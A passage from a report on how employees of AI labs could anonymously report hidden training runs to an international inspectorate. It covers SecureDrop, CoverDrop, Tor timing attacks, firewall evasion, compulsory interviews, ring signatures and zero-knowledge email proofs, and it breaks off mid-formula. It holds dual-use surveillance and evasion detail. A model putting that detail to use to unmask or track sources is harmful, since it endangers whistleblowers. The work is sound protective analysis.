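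Hush Line is the easiest of these systems to adopt. Hush Line's *Open Source Whistleblower Software Without Self-Hosting* advertises end-to-end encrypted tip lines and chat that sources can use without an account or download. Journalists at Reuters, the BBC and Bloomberg have tip lines on it, and the whistleblower collective Psst based its digital safe on the software. But many recipients share one host, so a legal order served on that host could affect all of them. An inspectorate could run the open-source code on its own server instead, but it would lose the convenience that makes Hush Line attractive.

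### When an attacker controls the web page

End-to-end encryption in a browser has a weakness that apps largely avoid. When someone installs an app, the operating system checks the developer's signature. A website's server sends the page's code again at each visit, and the browser runs it without any such check. HTTPS, the encrypted connection most websites use, prevents anyone from altering the code on its way from the server, but it does not verify that the server sent the code the developers published.

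An attacker who controls the server could add code to the submission page that copies the passphrase or the report before encryption. The attacker might be a hacker, a member of staff or a hosting company acting under a legal order. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *WEBCAT a tamper evident seal for the open web* warns that such a server could send the altered page to one chosen visitor and the genuine page to everyone else, making the attack hard to discover. Tor makes it harder to pick out a target because it hides from the server which visitor comes from the lab, but the attacker could still alter the page for every visitor.

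SecureDrop currently asks sources to turn JavaScript off to avoid malicious code, so the server has to encrypt their reports. The new protocol needs to run code in the browser. If an attacker could change that code unnoticed, the new protocol would protect reports no better than the current system does.

The remedy under development is WEBCAT, a browser extension that checks a website's code before the browser runs it. Developers publish a signed list of what the site should contain, and a public log records every version. If the code doesn't match the list, the page won't load. An attacker who replaced both the code and the list would leave a public record of the change.

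WEBCAT is still in alpha testing, and its download page, Freedom of the Press Foundation's *WEBCAT*, showed only 32 users in mid-2026. If police searched a source's laptop, finding such a rare extension could incriminate the source. The check would be much safer as a standard part of Tor Browser, where its presence would reveal nothing. The foundation hopes that browsers will eventually build it in. Until then, an inspectorate has to choose between a server that can read reports and browser code that most sources cannot verify.

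### Opening files safely

If an inspectorate accepts files from strangers, an adversary such as a government could pose as a source and submit a document that infects the reader's computer. The aim might be to steal other reports or only to learn that somebody had opened the file.

The offline viewing station handles this danger well because malware on it has no connection through which to send anything. SecureDrop Workstation is more convenient but relies on the isolation between its virtual machines. X41 D-Sec's *Review of SecureDrop Workstation* (2026) reports four vulnerabilities. One could have let a malicious source leak another source's document when the laptop converted files to PDF for printing. X41 D-Sec's *Code Audit of SecureDrop Electron Application* describes the underlying risk, which is that data from different sources could end up in the same virtual machine. The foundation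 fixed the printing flaw during the audit. Two other vulnerabilities could let an attacker who had already taken over the laptop's network component tamper with documents. These are still unfixed, pending a change to how the laptop and server communicate.

X41 D-Sec considered none of the four easy to exploit and praised the system's layered defences. That is reassuring for a newsroom, but an inspectorate should probably keep the offline machine, at least for first opening a file. The inspectorate would attract intelligence services willing to spend far more than an auditor, and a single leaked report could expose a source.

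Conversion tools add further protection. Dangerzone, which the Freedom of the Press Foundation also maintains, opens a document in an isolated environment, turns each page into a plain image and builds a new PDF from the images. This removes any active code in the original. The foundation says an independent review found no critical vulnerabilities, and the developers have started to build Dangerzone into SecureDrop Workstation.

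The converted copy has limits as evidence. Its hash no longer matches that of the file on the lab's servers, and it lacks the original's spreadsheet formulas, as well as hidden properties that might show when the file was created. The inspectorate should therefore keep the original, encrypted and unopened, and let readers work from the copy. Conversion does not remove identifying marks in the visible text. Training code and logs don't convert well to pages, so specialists would have to examine them on an offline machine.

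### What newsrooms found hard

The most detailed account of daily use, Columbia Journalism Review's *Guide to SecureDrop* (2016), is now ten years old. It draws on interviews with twelve journalists and three administrators at ten organisations. People at nine of the ten generally found the system valuable, though inconsistent. Checking it was technical and often tedious, and the editor of *The Intercept* said that the vast majority of leads came to nothing. The Tow Center's *Newsroom Practices*, part of the same study, reports that four or fewer reporters did the checking in most newsrooms, most commonly three times a week. Where a single technically skilled reporter ran the system, it went offline if that person left.

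SecureDrop has improved since. Freedom of the Press Foundation made printing and installation easier in 2025, then rewrote the program in which journalists read submissions. According to *The new SecureDrop Inbox is coming*, the new program will update faster over slow Tor connections, search message contents and resume large downloads after an interruption. Journalists long lacked these features, which suggests that the older system required considerable patience. Staff still need at least a day's training to use SecureDrop well.

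Delay would hurt an inspectorate more than a newspaper. Suppose the source at the invented lab feels safe logging in only once a week. If the inspectorate asks three questions one at a time, it will wait three weeks for all the answers, even if it checks its inbox every day. Asking them together would cut the wait to one week. Better still, the first form could ask for the dates, site and evidence that inspectors would need, so that the report is usable even if the source never logs in again.

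Receiving reports in several languages makes staffing harder. Everyone with a SecureDrop account at an organisation sees the same inbox, and the foundation recommends that one to three people check it. Three people are unlikely to read Mandarin, Korean, French and Arabic between them. Adding readers for each language would give more people access to every report, while a separate inbox for each language might depend on one person, the arrangement that failed in newsrooms. A sensible compromise would be to use one inbox, a small group of trained readers and a translation model running on the offline machine. The readers should never paste a report into an online translator, because that would disclose it to another company. A fluent speaker should check each translation before anyone acts on it, as well as any questions sent back, since a misunderstood question could waste another week.

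Copying newsroom habits can also be dangerous. The Columbia Journalism Review found that journalists and sources often began on SecureDrop and then moved to encrypted e-mail, chat or phone calls, partly because journalists prefer to know whom they are dealing with. Inspectorate staff who read submissions will be tempted to do the same when a promising source goes quiet for a week. They should stay on SecureDrop, even though it is slower, because a phone call would create the records that the source used SecureDrop to avoid.

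## Hiding that any contact took place

Encryption hides what a lab employee reports, but not that the employee's phone contacted the inspectorate. Tor hides who is talking to whom, so the government sees only that the phone connected to Tor. With cover traffic, the phone sends dummy messages every day that look just like real ones, which can hide whether the employee sent a report at all.

### How Tor works, and what timing reveals

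Tor passes traffic through relays that volunteers run around the world. The browser normally picks three and wraps each message in three layers of encryption. Each relay removes one layer and has access only to the addresses immediately before and after it on the path, so only the first relay has the employee's internet address and only the last has the destination. SecureDrop's server is inside the network, so it also connects through its own relays, and the two paths meet in the middle.

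*Tor*, by Dingledine, Mathewson and Syverson, describes the system as "low-latency", meaning that relays pass data on almost at once. This keeps browsing fast enough to be usable, but it also preserves the timing of the traffic. If the employee uploads a file at 11:10 p.m., a burst of about the same size reaches the inspectorate moments later. Somebody who watches both ends can match the two bursts without decrypting anything. The Tor Project's *About Tor* states that Tor does not defend against such an observer.

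Tor's designers treated this risk as tolerable because few adversaries see both ends of a connection. According to the Tor Project, an adversary who watches *c* of *n* relays sees both ends with a probability of roughly (*c*/*n*)², so watching a tenth of the relays would expose about 1% of connections. That estimate is far too low for the employee, because the inspected state can already watch every home connection on its territory. To see both ends, it only needs to watch the inspectorate's internet line as well.

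Matching flows is still error-prone. Wu, Divakaran and colleagues (2025), in *RECTor*, trained a neural network on recordings of automated browsers visiting 100 popular websites over the live Tor network. In the hardest test, only a tenth of the 500 flows at each end had a partner at the other. The network found 70% of the true pairs, but it also matched 20% of the unrelated ones. At that rate, a search of a million unrelated connections would produce 200,000 false matches.

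The method is much more useful against a short list. Suppose that all twelve people who know about the hidden run use Tor and that the government suspects them equally. At those error rates, a match multiplies the odds that a person is the source by 3.5, which raises the probability from 8% to 24%. Matches on three separate visits raise it to 80% if the errors are independent. These figures are only indicative, since the experiment used website visits rather than uploads to SecureDrop. But they suggest that a source should visit rarely, and that every follow-up question from the inspectorate adds to the risk of identification.

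Police have identified a Tor user partly by timing. *Is Tor still safe to use?* (isabela and pavel, 2024) discusses the German investigation, in which the attacks apparently took place between 2019 and 2021. The target used an outdated version of Ricochet, a chat program that stayed connected to Tor for long periods. The Tor Project believes that investigators discovered the target's entry relay, then used records of connection times to identify them. Tor has since added protection against the discovery of entry relays, and someone who opens Tor Browser briefly is less exposed than someone who stays online for hours.

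### The Harvard bomb threat

An investigator may not need to match any traffic if few of the suspects use Tor. On 16 December 2013, a student named Eldo Kim sent e-mails claiming that there were bombs on Harvard's campus. He used an anonymous e-mail account and Tor, but he connected through the university's own wireless network. According to an FBI affidavit reported by WBUR (2013), Harvard determined that he had accessed Tor over that network.

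Schneier (2013) infers in *Tor User Identified by FBI* from the criminal complaint that the FBI obtained a list of Harvard users who had accessed Tor and went through them one by one. The suspect, Kim, confessed. Tor had hidden which website he visited, as intended, but using it had put him on a short list.

Kim was hiding a hoax, but an inspected state could use the same method to identify a source. *CoverDrop: Blowing the Whistle Through A News App* (Ahmed-Rengers, Vasile and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a government that knows one of 67 civil servants leaked a document and checks which of them downloaded Tor. Connecting from a café would have helped Kim, because Harvard would have had no log of it. It helps less against a state that can collect records from every network and knows where its suspects' phones were.

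### How CoverDrop hides a message among dummies

CoverDrop starts from the observation that newspapers already have software on millions of phones. Researchers at the University of Cambridge designed it, and *The Guardian* built it into its news app. Hugenroth, Cutler and colleagues (2025), in *CoverDrop White Paper*, describe how it works:

1. When someone first opens the news app, it creates an encrypted file of fixed size and a queue of eight dummy messages. Every reader's phone has both, whether or not the reader ever contacts a journalist.
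2. Each time the reader leaves the app, it waits for a random period, typically averaging ten minutes, and then sends the first two messages in the queue. New dummies take their place.
3. A source who wants to contact a journalist chooses a passphrase-protected inbox in the app and types a message. The app compresses the text and pads it to 512 bytes, which usually leaves room for more than 800 characters. It encrypts the result for the journalist, then again for a server called the CoverNode.
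4. The encrypted message replaces the first dummy in the queue. The phone sends it when it would have sent the dummy, so the network traffic does not change.
5. The CoverNode, which stands on the newspaper's premises, collects a large number of messages and removes the outer layer of encryption. It discards the dummies, shuffles the real messages and adds new dummies until the batch reaches a fixed size. It cannot read the inner layer.
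6. Journalists' computers download the whole batch and try to decrypt every message. Each computer succeeds only with messages meant for that journalist.

Replies travel the same way in reverse. Every copy of the news app downloads the batches of replies, and the source's phone tries to open them after the source enters the passphrase. Someone watching the network therefore sees the same pattern of uploads and downloads from a source as from any other reader.

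Shuffling matters as well as padding, because if the CoverNode forwarded each real message as it arrived, an observer could work out which phone had just sent one. In an illustrative configuration, the node publishes 500 messages after receiving 500,000, or after an hour if it has received at least 100,000. An attacker might flood the node with messages until only one in the batch came from somebody else. To make this harder, the node encrypts outgoing messages again, so that attackers cannot recognise their own and rule them out.

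The encrypted file protects a source if the police seize their phone. The file is the same size on every phone, and the app updates the file's date each time anyone opens the news. According to the University of Cambridge, the app's start screen also looks the same whether or not the owner has an account. On phones with a suitable security chip, each guess at the three-word passphrase takes about a second, so trying all 470 billion combinations would take more than 14,000 years. Phones without such a chip need a five-word passphrase.

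### What CoverDrop assumes, and how it has fared

Hugenroth and colleagues assume an adversary who can watch all internet traffic, take over the newspaper's cloud services and seize a source's phone. That covers much of what an inspected state could do, but the design has important gaps. Spyware such as Pegasus can record the screen as the source types. Someone who secretly copies the phone's storage twice may see that the encrypted file has changed in a way that ordinary use would not explain.

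Sources must also trust the newspaper. Anyone who obtained the CoverNode's keys could tell real messages from dummies and, with network records, find the phones that sent them. An inspectorate could reduce this risk by passing messages through a chain of nodes run by different institutions, so that an attacker would have to compromise all of them.

CoverDrop carries only text, so the employee could describe the data centre's unexplained power use but could not attach the records. Messages can also take up to an hour in each direction, and the 2025 design fetches replies at most once a day. An hour's delay matters little to an inspectorate that might need weeks to arrange a visit.

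Before the launch, six auditors spent 44 working days on the system in January and February 2024. 7ASecurity's *Pentest Report* lists seven vulnerabilities, all of medium severity, and 26 recommendations. One flaw left messages readable on an unlocked Android phone because the app did not ask for the passphrase again. The developers fixed it during the audit. The result is encouraging, but the auditors tested reference versions of the apps rather than *The Guardian*'s own, and the program that journalists use was not ready.

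*The Guardian* first deployed the current version in April 2025 and announced it in June. Tobitt (2026), in *Guardian source messaging tech bringing in ‘much higher quality’ of tips*, interviewed Luke Hoyland, who leads the newspaper's developers for investigations. Hoyland called the quality of the messages "orders of magnitude better" than on other platforms and said they had led to front-page stories. The newspaper gave no examples, to protect its sources, so outsiders cannot check his claims. By March 2026 no other newsroom was known to have adopted the system. As with SecureDrop, journalists typically exchange a few messages with a source and then move to Signal or a phone call.

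### Which app could carry the channel?

An inspectorate needs an app that is common among lab staff, which matters more than its popularity in the country. If the government learns that the report from the invented lab came through *The Guardian*'s app, which a million people open each day, it will look for people who both use the app and knew about the run. If one in ten employees has the app, on average only about one of the other eleven people who know about the run will have it, which leaves roughly two possible sources, including the real one. If eight in ten employees have it, there will be about ten.

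The date someone installed an app can also help identify them as a source. Hoyland thinks it quite likely that many people in the United States download *The Guardian*'s app to contact the paper. An investigator with app store records could look for lab employees who installed it soon after the hidden run began. The inspectorate should encourage people to install the app long before they have anything to report, and never reveal which app carried a report.

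An app for reading research papers or managing code would suit AI engineers better than a newspaper's app, because they have a professional reason to open it in any country. But its owner would have to carry a channel that some governments regard as espionage, and could lose access to those countries' markets. China can easily ban popular apps that it does not control. In late 2016, Apple removed *The New York Times*'s app from its Chinese store after the authorities said that it violated local rules. The government would never ban a Chinese app such as WeChat, which is on nearly every phone in the country, but it can order the owner to alter it.

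The inspectorate's own app would be worse than either if installation were voluntary, because having it would single out an employee much as using Tor singled out Kim. The agreement could instead require every employee of a covered lab to install it. All twelve people who know about the run would then have the app, so having it would reveal nothing about which of them made a report.

Such an app could work with far fewer users than a newspaper has. At the white paper's illustrative rate of four messages per user per day, the lab's 5,000 phones would send 20,000 messages a day. The inspectorate could shuffle them once a day and still hide the source among the whole staff. Spyware is a greater difficulty. A compulsory app protects against a state that monitors the network, but a government determined to hide a run could put spyware on the phones of the few people who know about it and see what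 is on their screens.

### National firewalls and the tools that evade them

A state can also prevent sources from reaching the channel. Tor publishes the addresses of its ordinary relays to let browsers find them, so a censor can download the list and block every address. To get around this, Tor keeps some relays, called bridges, off the public list and gives out their addresses a few at a time. Censors respond by posing as users to collect bridge addresses. China's national filtering system, often called the Great Firewall, also probes servers. When it detects a connection that might be Tor, it connects to the same server, tries to use Tor's protocol and blocks the server if it responds as a Tor relay would.

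Tools such as obfs4 disguise a connection to a bridge by making every byte look random and by not responding to probes. But most connections begin with readable text or a recognisable greeting, so random-looking traffic is unusual. The Great Firewall began exploiting this in November 2021. On average, four of the eight bits in a random byte are set to 1. The firewall let a connection through if its first packet averaged at most 3.4 or at least 4.6 such bits per byte, contained enough readable text, or looked like a common web protocol. It could block the rest without knowing which tool had produced it. To limit the damage to innocent traffic, it applied the rule to only about a quarter of connections, and only to certain address ranges, mostly those of popular data centres.

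Newer tools instead make traffic look ordinary. WebTunnel makes a connection to a bridge look like a visit to a normal website, while Snowflake routes traffic through volunteers' browsers using the technology behind video calls. Another method, domain fronting, puts a harmless site's name on the visible part of a connection and the real destination inside the encryption, so a censor can't block one without blocking the other. Domain fronting works only if the companies that host both sites allow it, and 7ASecurity noted that Fastly, which delivers CoverDrop's traffic, planned to stop allowing it in February 2024.

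CoverDrop has a similar protection against blocking. Its designers argued in 2022 that a state would have to block the newspaper to block the channel, because both use the same servers. But the audit found that the test apps looked up separate web addresses for the messaging service without encryption, so a censor could have blocked the messages while leaving the news alone. The developers fixed this, but sharing servers would not deter a government that already bans the newspaper.

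Russia has moved from blocking particular tools towards allowing only approved services. It began blocking Tor widely in December 2021 and banned the promotion of circumvention tools in 2024. Since September 2025 it has fined people who deliberately search for material on its list of extremist content, including through a virtual private network (VPN). During the mobile internet shutdowns of 2025, it introduced lists of approved sites and apps that kept working. Disguising traffic is of little use under such a list unless the traffic imitates an approved service, and the state can put pressure on most of the owners of those services.

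A censor that fails to block a source's connection may still have recorded it, and can examine the record later with better methods. Unlike a blocked page, a log entry is invisible to the user. How much the entry reveals depends on how many colleagues have similar ones. In China, unauthorised VPNs are illegal but widespread, so a researcher who uses one to read foreign websites is one of many. An engineer who turns on Snowflake for the first time on the evening that a report reaches the inspectorate would stand out.

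### Post, travel and embassies

Post requires no technical skill and can carry a memory card holding more data than SecureDrop accepts. Ahmed-Rengers and colleagues note that cameras may record the sender, the postmark gives an approximate location, and a return address would identify the source. Anyone who sees an envelope addressed to the inspectorate can also tell that contact took place, so the inspectorate would need ordinary-looking addresses in several countries and would have to replace them often. Post works best for a source who can send documents once and then stay silent.

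Meeting an inspector abroad allows a proper conversation, but it leaves a border record. In the invented example earlier, a recent trip was one of the clues that raised the probability that a suspect was the source to 69%. A large AI conference provides better cover, because many people from the same lab attend for ordinary reasons. The inspectorate could send staff to every major conference, whether or not it expects to meet a source there. Meeting abroad is still impossible for anyone whose government has withheld their passport, and this may happen first to employees with access to a secret project.

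An embassy is closer, but police can watch the entrance and obtain records of which phones were nearby. Someone applying for a visa has an innocent reason to go in. But the embassy's state has its own interests, and its intelligence officers may want the report more than the inspectorate does. A source could reduce that risk by handing over a memory card encrypted with the inspectorate's public key, but the embassy would still know who delivered it.

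### Interviewing everyone

All these routes require the source to do something most colleagues do not. Private interviews under the agreement avoid this if every employee in a defined group must attend, because attendance then gives the government no reason to suspect the source more than the other eleven. Unlike CoverDrop, an interview also works for someone whose phone contains spyware, provided everyone leaves their devices outside.

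The interviews have to look identical from outside. Baker and colleagues' proposal for secure buildings already includes visits of equal length. Inspectors should also ask everybody the same opening questions and wait before acting on an answer, so that an inspection does not come right after the interview that prompted it. If each interview lasts half an hour, five inspectors who each interview for five hours a day would need three days to cover the 150 members of the main training team and 100 days to cover all 5,000 staff.

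Follow-up questions are harder to hide. If the inspectorate called back the source and a random tenth of the staff, a callback would raise the odds that a person is the source tenfold. Among the twelve who know about the run, only about one other person would be called back. It is safer to recall the entire team, or to interview everyone again at fixed intervals and save the questions for the next round.

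Privacy must be compulsory too, as the UN's experience in Iraq showed. In November 2002, Security Council Resolution 1441 gave weapons inspectors the right to interview Iraqi officials and scientists in private. In January 2003, the chief inspector, Hans Blix, told the Council that his team had asked to interview eleven people in Baghdad and none would speak without an Iraqi official present. If people can refuse a private interview, they can show loyalty by refusing, so anyone who accepts invites suspicion. An AI agreement should therefore count it as a violation by the state if a listed employee does not attend alone.

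A state could still order employees to record their interviews secretly or question them afterwards. Searching everyone for recorders would address the secret recording. A source who was questioned would have to lie convincingly, but so many people would have attended that the government could not question all of them closely. It would probably concentrate on the twelve.

The government's simplest countermeasure would be to move those twelve, before the inspectors arrive, to an institute outside the agreement. The inspectorate could detect this by comparing each staff list with the previous one and with the names on the lab's publications, and could then insist on interviewing anyone missing from the latest list.

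## Proving one's employer or role without giving a name

The inspectorate cannot tell a source who hides their identity well from a prankster, or from a government that wants inspectors inside a rival's lab. Inspectors can check each person's identity in compulsory interviews, but someone who reports through SecureDrop or an app has to show in another way that they work at the lab.

Staff at AI companies already use a weak form of such proof. In July 2026, 1,134 of them signed a letter asking the US government to support tools for pacing automated AI development, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The copy of the public list in akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) gives no name for 267 of them (24%). About half of the more than 450 Google and OpenAI employees who signed an earlier letter on military AI also withheld their names.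 Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* reports that the organisers had verified all the signatories as current employees.

Such signers are anonymous to the public, but perhaps not to the organisers. An organiser who checks a signer by writing to their work address knows that address, and so can offer only confidentiality rather than anonymity.

### The statement to be proved

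A source needs to prove a statement of the form "I am one of the people who hold X", where X might be a private key, a credential or access to a work e-mail account. A good proof convinces the inspectorate that the statement is true without revealing anything about which of those people made it. Many of the methods below use a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic proof that reveals nothing except that the statement is true.

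Proving membership does not prove that a report is true. A real employee can lie or repeat a rumour, and an outsider may have found a genuine document. The proof also shows only that somebody holds a member's key, so a thief who copies an engineer's key can pass as the engineer. An inspectorate can reasonably use membership to decide which reports to read first, but it needs other evidence before it accuses anybody.

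### A ring of three

Rivest, Shamir and Tauman invented the ring signature for almost exactly this purpose in *How to Leak a Secret* (2001). In their example, a cabinet member wants to convince a journalist that a leak comes from the cabinet without revealing which member leaked it. The signer lists a "ring" of possible signers and produces a signature that any one of them could have made.

Suppose that Ana, Ben and Chen work at the invented lab. Each has published a rule that anyone can apply to a number but only its owner can reverse. In this toy version, all arithmetic wraps around at 33, so 41 becomes 8. Ana's rule is to raise a number to the 7th power, Ben's is to cube it, and Chen's is to raise it to the 9th power. Ben wants to sign a report:

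1. He hashes the report to get a scrambling rule that is specific to it. Here the rule is "double the number and add 4".
2. He picks a random starting number, 12, and random numbers for his colleagues, 2 for Ana and 5 for Chen.
3. He applies their public rules to those numbers, which gives 29 for Ana and 20 for Chen.
4. He now needs a result of his own that closes the ring. Starting from 12, one adds each person's result in turn and scrambles the total each time, and the last total must be 12 again. Working forwards from Ana and backwards from Chen, Ben finds that his result must be 3.
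5. He uses his private key to reverse his own rule and finds that 9 gives 3.

The signature consists of the three public rules, the starting number 12 and the numbers 2, 9 and 5. The inspectorate checks it by going round the ring:

| Member | Number in the signature | After the public rule | Added to the running total | After scrambling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 | 29 | 12 + 29 = 41, or 8 | 20 |
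| Ben | 9 | 3 | 20 + 3 = 23 | 17 |
| Chen | 5 | 20 | 17 + 20 = 37, or 4 | 12 |

The ring closes, which shows that one of the three people reversed a rule. If Ana had signed, she would have picked Ben's and Chen's numbers at random and solved for her own, and the result would look the same. Even the best guess at the signer has only a one in three chance of being right.

Real keys have about 600 digits, and the real scheme scrambles with a proper encryption algorithm. Rivest and colleagues first considered combining the results with a simple bitwise operation instead, but found that a forger could then close a large ring without anyone's private key.

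The anonymity is "unconditional", meaning that unlimited computing power would not help to identify the signer. Someone with a quantum computer could break the keys and forge new signatures, but could not find out who made the old ones. Police who seized the private keys of all three colleagues could not find out either.

The signer can also add the inspectorate's key to the ring. This makes the signature deniable, like messages in the SecureDrop Protocol. The inspectorate knows that it didn't sign the report, but nobody can prove that to others. Rivest and colleagues describe a two-member version of this technique for companies that exchange draft contracts.

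Ring signatures have two drawbacks. Every member needs a published key that the inspectorate can tie to the lab, and most employees have none. Some engineers have published keys because the code-hosting site GitHub publishes those its users upload, but the source would have to work out which accounts belong to colleagues. The signature also gets longer as the ring gets larger. With 2,048-bit keys, the signature for a ring of all 5,000 staff would be about 2.7 megabytes, which SecureDrop could accept but which would not fit in CoverDrop's 512-byte messages.

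### Managers and issuers

In a group signature, which David Chaum and Eugène van Heyst introduced in 1991, a manager sets up the group and gives each member a key for signing on its behalf. Outsiders cannot tell which member signed, but the manager can, and may reveal the signer's identity if a member misbehaves. The scheme would therefore be useless to a source if the lab were the manager. The inspectorate could manage the group instead, but it could then look up any source's name, so the source would have confidentiality rather than anonymity.

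Anonymous credentials also need somebody to set them up, but that issuer need not be able to identify the user later. The simplest kind relies on a blind signature. Let the issuer's public key be (*n*, *e*) and its private key *d*. The employee picks a random serial number *m* and a random disguise *r*, and sends the issuer *m* · *r*ᵉ. The issuer checks that the employee is on the staff list and signs what it received, which gives

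(*m* · *r*ᵉ)ᵈ = *m*ᵈ · *r* (mod *n*).

The employee divides by *r* and is left with *m*ᵈ, the issuer's valid signature on *m*. The issuer has never seen *m*, so it cannot recognise the number when someone later presents it with a report. (Real systems hash the serial number first, to prevent forgeries.)

If someone presents the same serial number twice, the inspectorate can link the two uses. With more advanced credentials, the holder keeps the signature secret and gives a zero-knowledge proof of having one, so the inspectorate cannot link one use to the next. These credentials can also contain several facts, such as employer, team and expiry date, and the holder chooses which to reveal.

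The methods differ most in whose help the source needs:

| Method | Who must act beforehand | Who can identify the source from the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Ring signature | Nobody, if all members already have published keys | Nobody |
| Group signature | A manager, who gives every member a key | The manager |
| Anonymous credential | An issuer, who gives every member a credential | Nobody, if the issuer signs blindly |
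| E-mail proof | Nobody, if the employer's server already signs its mail | Anyone who can match the proof to a particular e-mail |

### Proofs from work e-mail

An e-mail proof needs no new keys because most mail servers already sign what they send under DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM), a standard that helps recipients detect forged senders. As ZK Email's *DKIM Verification* explains, the sending server hashes the message body, puts the hash in a header, and then signs a hash of selected headers, commonly including the sender, recipient, subject and date. The signature therefore covers the text as well as the addresses. Anyone can look up the public key in the internet's domain name system (DNS). The signature belongs to the company, and the employee has no part in making it.

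A source who forwarded a signed e-mail would reveal their name along with their employer. Londhe, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Generalized Regular Expression Matching for Anonymized Email Verification*, built a system that keeps the e-mail on the source's computer. The inspectorate would receive the mail server's public key, a text pattern, the text that the pattern extracts from the e-mail, and a proof. The proof establishes that the source has an e-mail with a valid signature under that key, and that the pattern extracts the given text from it. If the pattern extracts only what follows the @ sign in the sender's address, the inspectorate learns only the domain and cannot distinguish between proofs from two employees of the same lab.

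The pattern has to be strict because someone could cheat by typing a line that looks like a sender's address into the body of a message. Checking patterns inside a proof used to be slow because the proof had to simulate every step of the search. In the new system, the source's computer finds the match first, then proves only that each step of the match was legitimate. This made pattern proofs two to six times faster in tests on short inputs.

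The fastest complete e-mail proof took 3.8 seconds on a recent MacBook Pro, and the fastest check took about 200 milliseconds. These two figures come from different versions of the system:

| | UltraHonk version | Groth16 version |
|---|---|---|
| Time to make a proof | 3.8–15.1 seconds | 6.9–33 seconds |
| Time to check it | 1.7–5.8 seconds | 0.188 seconds |
| Size of the proof | 14,080 bytes | 805 bytes |
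| Trusted setup | None | One for each type of proof |

An inspectorate that receives a few reports a day can wait six seconds for a check. Trusted setup is a greater concern, because anyone who kept a copy of the secret it generates could forge proofs. The UltraHonk version therefore suits an inspectorate better, unless the proof has to be sent through CoverDrop. The UltraHonk proof would fill at least 28 CoverDrop messages, which would take at least a week to send at four a day, while the Groth16 proof would fit into two.

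Such a proof does not establish that the source works at the lab, because anyone who has received an email from the lab, such as a journalist or a rejected job applicant, has a message with the right signature. The source has to show something only an employee would have.

### Harvard's tools for Psst

In 2025, Harvard's Applied Social Media Lab built three prototypes for Psst, the whistleblower collective, that let a source prove their employer or role without giving a name. Trapp, an engineer at the lab, describes how they work. The lab also put one of them, which uses e-mail, online as a live demonstration.

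One tool uses the company's network address as evidence that a source works there. Large organisations have well-known blocks of internet addresses (Apple's contains nearly 17 million), so a server can detect that a visitor is connecting from inside the company. The tool hides the visit from the employer through domain fronting, which reveals only a harmless website's name to the company's network. The server then gives the source a signed token as proof that an anonymous user was recently on that network. The source can present the token later from somewhere else.

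A notarised web session lets a source prove that a site such as LinkedIn, which has already checked their work email address, displayed a verified address at the company, while blacking out their name. A screenshot of the profile would prove little because it is easy to fake. A recording of the encrypted connection would not be enough either, because the user's browser normally has the same session key as the website, so the user could invent the website's side of the conversation. The open-source tool TLSNotary prevents this by splitting the key between the browser and a second computer, the notary, which cannot read the page.

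Many outsiders have e-mails from the lab, so having one doesn't prove that someone works there. The coded e-mail addresses this problem. The tool generates a random grocery list, and the employee sends it from their work account to a personal one. Six items drawn from a hundred would give about 1.2 billion possible lists, so an outsider is very unlikely to have an old e-mail that matches. The employee uploads the message, and the server checks its DKIM signature and the list before issuing a credential. Whoever runs the server could read the address in the message, so an inspectorate should combine the grocery list with a zero-knowledge proof like that of Londhe and colleagues, which keeps the address on the source's computer.

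### Five hard cases

The table tests these tools and ring signatures on cases that an inspectorate would certainly meet.

| | Company network address | Notarised web session | Coded e-mail | Ring signature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employer keeps logs | Risky on a work laptop | Safe from the employer on a private device | Dangerous, because the server may keep the list and the sender's name | Safe if the key is on a private device |
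| Contractor has no company address | Works from the lab's offices | Fails | Fails | Works with a published key |
| Former employee applies | Fails | Works if they verified the address before leaving | Fails once the account closes | Works if the inspectorate accepts old keys |
| Employer forges a source | Easy | Possible with invented staff | Easy | Possible with invented staff |
| One person poses as many | Easy | Needs several accounts, or a site that allows repeated proofs | Easy | Easy |

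Logs are especially dangerous with the coded e-mail, because a lab that learns the list from a stolen inspectorate file can search its mail archive and find the sender. A zero-knowledge proof does not prevent this, since the inspectorate has to know the list to check it. The inspectorate should delete each list immediately after checking it. It should also vary the kind of message, because a lab that has read about grocery lists could look for them. With twelve suspects, the lab could read everything they had sent home that month.

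The network method has a similar weakness on work laptops, because many employers install their own certificate on them, which lets the company decrypt web traffic and see where a disguised connection is going. A private phone on the office Wi-Fi avoids that, but visitors may be able to use the same Wi-Fi. The notarised session leaves nothing in the lab's logs if the source uses a private device at home, but LinkedIn knows whose profile it displayed, and a state might be able to compel it to hand over its records. LinkedIn also closed its last app for mainland China in 2023, so few engineers there are likely to have a verified profile.

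A technician who works for a supplier may be the first person to notice a data centre's unexplained power use. The technician could prove that they work for the supplier, and the inspectorate could check that the supplier works for the lab. But if the supplier has only three people at the site, this proof would reveal almost as much as a name.

Former employees may have less to lose by talking, but they need proof from when they worked at the lab. A payslip notice from an outside payroll company would be better evidence than an ordinary work e-mail, because few people other than employees receive one. If it went to a private address, the lab's mail server would have no copy. The proof could reveal the employer, month and year while hiding the day and the amount.

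The inspectorate can accept old e-mails as proof only while it can trust the keys that signed them. Companies typically replace their DKIM keys every 6 to 24 months, so the inspectorate would need a dated archive of them. It should collect the keys from several countries, because a state that tampers with DNS answers could plant a false one. A lab could also undermine this kind of proof by publishing its old private keys when it replaces them, as some researchers have proposed companies do. Anyone could then forge old e-mails from the lab, so genuine ones would prove nothing unless the source had used them before the keys were published.

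None of these methods stops the employer from forging a source. Londhe and colleagues assume honest mail servers, and acknowledge that the sending server can sign a message in any user's name. The lab could invent engineers and give each an email address and a LinkedIn profile. It could also order loyal employees to send false reports with genuine credentials, which cryptography cannot detect. A state might do this to waste the inspectors' time or to learn how they react to a particular claim.

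Psst accepts some risk of impostors. Its fieldwork suggested that outsiders seldom pose as insiders at large technology companies and government agencies, and that lawyers or journalists would later catch any false reports. An inspectorate should be less confident, because governments have much stronger reasons to deceive it. Proof of employment would still keep out most pranksters and force a rival state to recruit an employee or break into the lab's systems.

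### One-time tags

Two reports about the hidden run are much better evidence if they come from different people. With ordinary ring signatures, nobody can tell whether the same person signed both. The same Harvard project's Rendezvous Protocol, which keeps reports sealed until enough of them match, would be easy to trick if one employee could submit all the matching reports.

A one-time tag, which cryptographers call a nullifier, solves this problem. Each credential contains a secret number *s* that only its holder knows. For each report, the holder's computer calculates

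*t* = hash(*s*, *c*),

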